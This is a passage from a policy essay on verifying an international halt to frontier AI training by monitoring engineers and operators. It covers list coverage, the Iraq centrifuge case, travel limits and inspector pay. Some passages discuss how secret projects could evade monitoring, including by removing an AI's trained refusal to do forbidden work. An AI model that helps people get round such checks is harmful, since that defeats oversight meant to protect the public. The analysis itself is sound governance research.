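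In any year with no secret project, every alarm is false, and investigators would look into 50 innocent people from the lab list and 500 from the GPU list. If 100,000 people actually have large-scale GPU experience, the GPU list would yield 1,000.

The regime could reach more of the missing witnesses by adding the operators of declared clusters, whose employers already have to deal with inspectors. This would take less effort than a worldwide register of everyone who has ever tuned a GPU. Suppose it adds 5,000 names to the lab list and raises coverage of operators from 20% to 60%. The combined list would then cover 114 of the 200 participants, produce about 100 false alarms a year and need 50 inspectors.

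The calculation assumes that the violator doesn't know or care who is on the list. A careful state would recruit people who aren't on it, which is hard only if those people can't do the job. A project that avoided the staff of the leading labs would have to do without much of the available research experience. Avoiding all the listed operators would probably do it little harm, since a capable engineer from another industry can learn to run 1,000 GPUs. Watching operators is therefore useful for catching projects that draw on existing staff and sites, but much less useful for catching projects that start with newcomers at a new site.

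### The engineers who helped Iraq build centrifuges

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, and building one that doesn't break takes a lot of tacit knowledge. In the late 1980s, German engineers who had worked for MAN Technologie, a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, secretly sold Iraq centrifuge drawings and advice. With their help, Iraq switched from an older, less promising type of machine to a modern design and had a working test centrifuge by 1990.

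A register of leading scientists would probably have missed the engineers who helped Iraq, because they were neither prominent nuclear physicists nor senior officials. Export controls on centrifuge parts didn't stop them either, since much of what they delivered was on paper or in their heads. But because their skill was rare, knowing who they were helped inspectors work out which design Iraq was pursuing and which materials and machine tools it must have bought.

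Inspectors entered Iraq in 1991, but much of this detail emerged only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected and the government handed over a large store of documents. A German court convicted one of the engineers, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999. Mahdi Obeidi, the Iraqi scientist who had led the centrifuge work, kept drawings and components buried in his garden until 2003, although inspectors had long known who he was.

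The case supports both sides of the argument about monitoring people. A few engineers with practical knowledge changed what a state could build, and tracing them was informative. But a defector and a pile of documents revealed more than years of questioning, which fits Harack and colleagues' doubts about interviewing scientists in a state that can punish them.

Kernel engineers also differ from centrifuge specialists in that the code they write may already be public. Iraq needed someone to bring it Urenco's designs because they were classified, whereas DeepSeek put its kernels on the internet. An engineer who moved to a secret AI project would mainly bring the ability to adapt public code to the project's chips and to find out why a training run is slow, and an AI system can now do part of that work.

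### Travel limits on AI staff

States have monitored and restricted technical specialists before. Harack and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which limited where its staff could live and travel and whom they could meet.

China appears to have begun doing something similar in AI. In early 2025, American newspapers and technology sites reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. The reports relied on unnamed sources and did not establish how many people the limits affected or what work they did, so they can't show whether China regards kernel engineers as more sensitive than scientists.

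If the reports are right, the Chinese government or DeepSeek's owner already has a working list of people whose knowledge it wants to keep. A state that tracks its own specialists could declare them to inspectors, which would make a people-based regime easier. But it could also obstruct one. Harack and colleagues consider a scheme that would regularly send designated employees to a neutral place, where each could say privately whether the rules were being broken, and a state that holds its specialists' passports decides who can go.

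The purpose of the monitoring matters too. A government that restricts travel wants to keep knowledge in the country, while foreign inspectors would want to learn at least the part that bears on violations. The same list of names can serve either aim, but a government has good reason not to share it, because it would show a rival's intelligence service whom to recruit.

### Objections to monitoring people

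Scher acknowledges that without safeguards, governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. His list includes polygraphs, sting operations and monitoring software on work devices. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a way to make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

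Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They add that governments already run extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. This answer will persuade only readers who share their view of where AI is heading, and it does little to protect an engineer whose own government misuses the list. The better reply is to choose methods that intrude less, such as a whistleblower channel, which doesn't require physical surveillance of engineers and which Scher regards as one of the mechanisms least open to abuse.

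Infrastructure engineers have skills with many uses, so they can move from a frontier lab to a cloud company, a trading firm or a weather service without doing anything suspicious. Tracking job changes would therefore produce many false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point about hardware. A GPU cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors who find one learn less than inspectors who find sarin, which is a weapon.

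Inspectors could look at the work instead of the person. Scher proposes that an AI system review the code at high-risk organizations and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. A backward pass, or code that combines gradients across thousands of GPUs, would be a fairly clear sign of training, because a company that only serves finished models needs neither. It would not prove a violation, because the draft agreement would still allow smaller training runs. Kernels for the forward pass are less useful as evidence, since they look much the same in training and serving. Code review would also miss secret projects, which would not submit their code.

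**AI systems that replace the people.** Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A project that once needed 300 participants might then need 30, which by the earlier formula would lower the chance of exposure from 95% to 26%.

Automation would affect the three groups differently. Kernel writing seems easier to automate than research, so kernel engineers may be among the first to become unnecessary. Baker and colleagues expect that organizations would still need leaders, people to build and maintain data centres, and perhaps human overseers. Operators who handle the physical machines could thus remain useful witnesses after most of the engineers and scientists have gone. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could remove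 that behaviour or never install it, but at least one person would have to make that choice and would therefore know about it.

Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But Scher concludes that once AI systems can do the research, computing power is the only necessary input, and the hardest task is finding secret data centres. At that stage, electricians who work on data centres would matter more to inspectors than kernel engineers.

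**Inspectors need the same skills as the engineers** to judge whether an engineer's account of a training run is plausible. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine-learning engineers on frontier AI. They warn that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so an inspector's knowledge would go out of date much faster than a chemist's.

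Matching private pay would cost little for a group of governments. Fifty inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates it cost to pre-train GPT-4.5. Pay rules may be a harder problem, because an international organization would have to let an engineer earn several times as much as its director. Not every inspector needs to be an engineer, since comparing the number of GPUs in a building with the number declared takes less expertise than recognizing a new training method.

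An agreement that stopped frontier training would also leave many of the people who know how to do it looking for work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. A similar programme could hire former lab engineers as inspectors. This would supply the skills inspections need and give some of the people most able to join a secret project a reason not to. One risk is that the engineers would learn from the other countries' code they examine, and some may later return to industry.
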